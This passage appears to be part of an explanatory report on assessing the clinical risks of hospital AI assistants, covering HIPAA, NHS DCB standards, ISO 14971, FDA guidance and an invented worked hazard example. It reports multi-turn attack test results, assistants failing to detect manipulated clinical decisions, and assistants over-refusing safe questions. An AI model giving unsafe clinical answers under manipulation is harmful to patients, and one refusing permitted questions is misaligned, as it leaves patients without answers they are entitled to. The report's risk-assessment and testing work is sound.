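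The conversations without tampering may matter more than the tampered ones. The paper reports four unsafe replies in total from these conversations, but its breakdown by type of case lists only one. Depending on which count is right, 1,000 ordinary conversations about similar cases would produce between 9 and 37 unsafe answers, at least about as many as ten tampered conversations would. The flagship models gave no unsafe answers without tampering, but 15 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 18%.

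Other tests suggest that short trials miss many unsafe replies. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) reported that, under the strongest attack, one small model's rate of unsafe replies rose from 35% at the first turn to 79% at the fourth. For harmful advice, the rate rose from 6% to 62%, so a tester who sent one message per conversation would have measured only 6%.

Models seem to protect data better than clinical decisions. In the medical part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attempts to obtain unnecessary personal data were among the least successful against leading models. Models found manipulated clinical decisions harder to detect because they often looked medically plausible. When there was no attack, ignoring a patient's allergy was by far the most common of eight kinds of failure. A hospital that tested only for data leaks could easily miss these clinical failures and conclude that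 its assistant was safe.

### HIPAA covers the records

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of risks to electronic health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that the assessment covers the information's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The organisation must identify where it holds the information, document threats and weaknesses, review existing safeguards, estimate likelihood and impact, assign risk levels, list corrective actions and keep the analysis up to date.

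HHS suggests that an organisation might average its likelihood and impact levels, but it does not prescribe a method. Averaging would give Nagaraja and Bahsi's four risks scores of 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, again in the same order.

HHS defines impact as impact on the organisation, and a HIPAA risk analysis covers risks to information. An AI assistant's wrong answer about ibuprofen leaves the patient's record private, accurate and available. A hospital could complete its HIPAA analysis without rating that answer, so it needs a separate clinical assessment.

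The analysis still matters to regulators. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the four ransomware settlements it examines all involved a failure to do this analysis properly. Proposed changes would require organisations to update the analysis at least every 12 months and run penetration tests every year, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that HHS has postponed the final rule from May 2026 and now lists it as a long-term action. The law firm expects only some of the proposals to survive.

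### The NHS standards and ISO 14971

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for the safety of health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use their systems. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report. A hospital can ask for this report and must then assess the risks of using the system with its own staff, patients and other software.

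*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) describes both DCB standards as mandatory, but NHS England says the law currently requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. New powers allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately cover AI. Its consultation on revising them was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

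A published safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains a full hazard matrix, in which the severity level depends on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several.

| Severity | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience | Not applicable |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience |
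| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | Not applicable | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |

The matrix then gives a rating from 1 to 5:

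| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A rating of 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and a rating of 2 only when further reduction would cost more than it is worth. A rating of 1 needs no action. A catastrophic hazard scores at least 3, however unlikely it is.

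On this scale, a leak of 10,000 appointment times that causes only upset is "significant", two levels below a single death. More harmful leaks rank higher. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of an assistant that releases a list of patients with HIV. If this caused several of them severe psychological trauma, it would be "major", the same level as one death.

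The likelihood levels have no numbers, so a team could easily make the same mistake as the bank's team, which rated frequent fee errors as "possible". "Low" means that the hazard could occur but will not on the great majority of occasions. An assistant that gets one question in 1,000 wrong fits that definition even if it answers so many questions that errors are frequent.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. Manufacturers identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks, and tell users what risk remains. Shahidipour points out that the standard covers harm to users as well as patients, and that manufacturers don't have to share their risk files with a hospital. Meeting ISO 14971 does not remove the need to meet DCB0129 where both apply. The NHS standards apply to a software medical device only if it forms part of a health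 IT system.

More changes are likely. The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The medicines regulator is also starting a new phase of its AI testing programme, on how to monitor devices after launch.

### When an assistant becomes a medical device

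The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so a developer has to know whether an assistant is one. The FDA revised two relevant guidance documents on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither specifically mentions AI.

Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* summarises the two exceptions. The first covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, with limits on time-critical uses. The second covers products for general health or a healthy lifestyle that would do little harm if wrong. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that wellness products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment.

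An assistant that gives tips on sleeping better could fit the wellness exception. One that tells a patient on warfarin whether to take ibuprofen would probably be a medical device. It doesn't fit the wellness exception because it advises on treatment, and it doesn't fit the exception for health professionals' software because its user is a patient. An assistant that gives appointment times or general information from a leaflet is much less likely to count as a device.

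In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach, which is not yet a rule, but wants the FDA to refine it.

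### A hospital's patient assistant

Suppose an English hospital plans an assistant for its patient app. The assistant will answer questions about appointments and medicines, and it can read the patient's own record. The hospital expects 240,000 conversations a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

The clinical safety officer first defines each NHS likelihood level by how often patients would be harmed. "Very high" means more than 12 patients a year, "high" 1 to 12 a year, "medium" one every 1 to 10 years, "low" one every 10 to 100 years, and "very low" anything rarer.

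In about 24,000 conversations a year, users ask the assistant whether a medicine is safe to take. In tests, 3% of its answers are wrong, which would mean about 720 wrong answers a year. Pharmacists estimate that one wrong answer in 40 would put a patient in hospital and one in 1,000 would kill a patient. In another 1,200 conversations, users mention a possible emergency, such as chest pain. The assistant misses 5% of these, or 60, and doctors expect the delay to kill or permanently disable one patient in 30.

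| Hazard | Patients harmed a year | Severity and likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine advice, hospital treatment | 18 | Considerable, very high | 4 |
| Wrong medicine advice, death | 0.72 | Major, medium | 3 |
| Missed emergency, death or permanent incapacity | 2 | Major, high | 4 |
| Another patient's test result appears, severe trauma | 2 | Considerable, high | 3 |
| Wrong appointment time | 200 | Minor, very high | 3 |

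The hospital can't launch the assistant while the two hazards are rated 4. The three hazards rated 3 include both a death about every 17 months and 200 wasted journeys, so the hospital should record the number of patients affected beside each rating and deal with the deaths first.

The health service starts by narrowing the assistant's scope, so that it will no longer judge symptoms or advise anyone to start, stop or change a medicine. Before the assistant answers a medicine question, ordinary software checks the patient's record for drugs on a high-risk list, such as warfarin and insulin. If it finds one, it sends the question to a pharmacist. This works even if the patient forgets to mention a drug, as long as the record is complete. Pharmacists receive about 4,800 of these questions a year, which take 400 hours at five minutes each.

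For the other 19,200 questions, the assistant can use only leaflets that the hospital's pharmacists have approved, and a checker blocks any claim without a supporting passage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list freshness checks among the defences for retrieved documents, so each leaflet gets an owner and an expiry date. In tests, 0.5% of answers are now wrong, or 96 a year. Because the riskiest drugs are now excluded, pharmacists expect one wrong answer in 400 to lead to hospital treatment, or about one patient every four years. The severity is still "considerable" but the likelihood is now "medium", which gives a rating of 3.

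The hospital then has to show that reducing the risk further is impractical. Sending every medicine question to a pharmacist would take another 1,600 pharmacist hours a year, or 6,400 hours for each case of hospital treatment it prevented. The safety officer could reasonably accept the risk rating of 3, since pharmacists would probably prevent more harm by spending those hours on the wards.

For emergencies, the hospital adds a check for warning signs. When the check finds one, it shows the emergency number and alerts a nurse. It misses six of the 1,200 cases, so the expected harm falls from two patients a year to one every five years, and the rating falls to 3. For test results, the login determines which record the assistant can open. Engineers test every route to other records, and the rating falls to 2.

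Incident review can't depend on complaints, because a patient who arrives with internal bleeding may never mention a conversation with the assistant about a sore knee. The hospital should compare admissions for medicine-related harm with the assistant's logs, and ask pharmacists to report wrong answers that did no harm. At the expected error rate, reading 100 random medicine answers a week should also reveal about 26 errors a year. The safety officer adds each confirmed error to the hazard log and decides whether the risk rating is still correct.

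### The harm from refusing or escalating too often

The emergency check also flags 5% of the 238,800 conversations that contain no emergency. Nurses therefore receive 11,940 false alarms and 1,194 real ones a year, about 36 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, the alerts take nearly 2,200 hours a year. If the same nurses answer the hospital's advice line, people with real emergencies may wait longer there.

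The hospital could make the check less sensitive. Suppose it then flagged 1% of harmless conversations but missed 3% of emergencies.

| | Sensitive check | Less sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 11,940 | 2,388 |
| Missed emergencies a year | 6 | 36 |
| Deaths or permanent incapacity a year | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Rating | 3 | 4 |

The second setting avoids about 9,600 alerts a year but results in one more death or permanent disability. It would be safer only if those extra alerts caused more than one such case. This is unlikely if the nurses have time to spare, but possible if the alerts delay calls about strokes. The hospital has to measure waiting times to find out. It could also keep the sensitive check, show the emergency number immediately and ask one fixed question, such as whether the pain is happening now, before alerting a nurse. The hospital would need to test that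 question separately, because some patients play down their symptoms.

Refusals can hurt patients too. Someone who asks whether to take an antibiotic with food, and is only told to see a doctor, may guess or stop taking it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list over-refusal among the risks of training a model to be safe, and calibrating refusals among the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that adding safeguards can make over-refusal worse than expected from testing each safeguard separately.

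The hazard log should include "patient gets no answer to a safe question", with its own severity and likelihood. Testers can ask 500 questions that the approved leaflets answer and count both wrong answers and refusals, because counting only wrong answers would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused every question.
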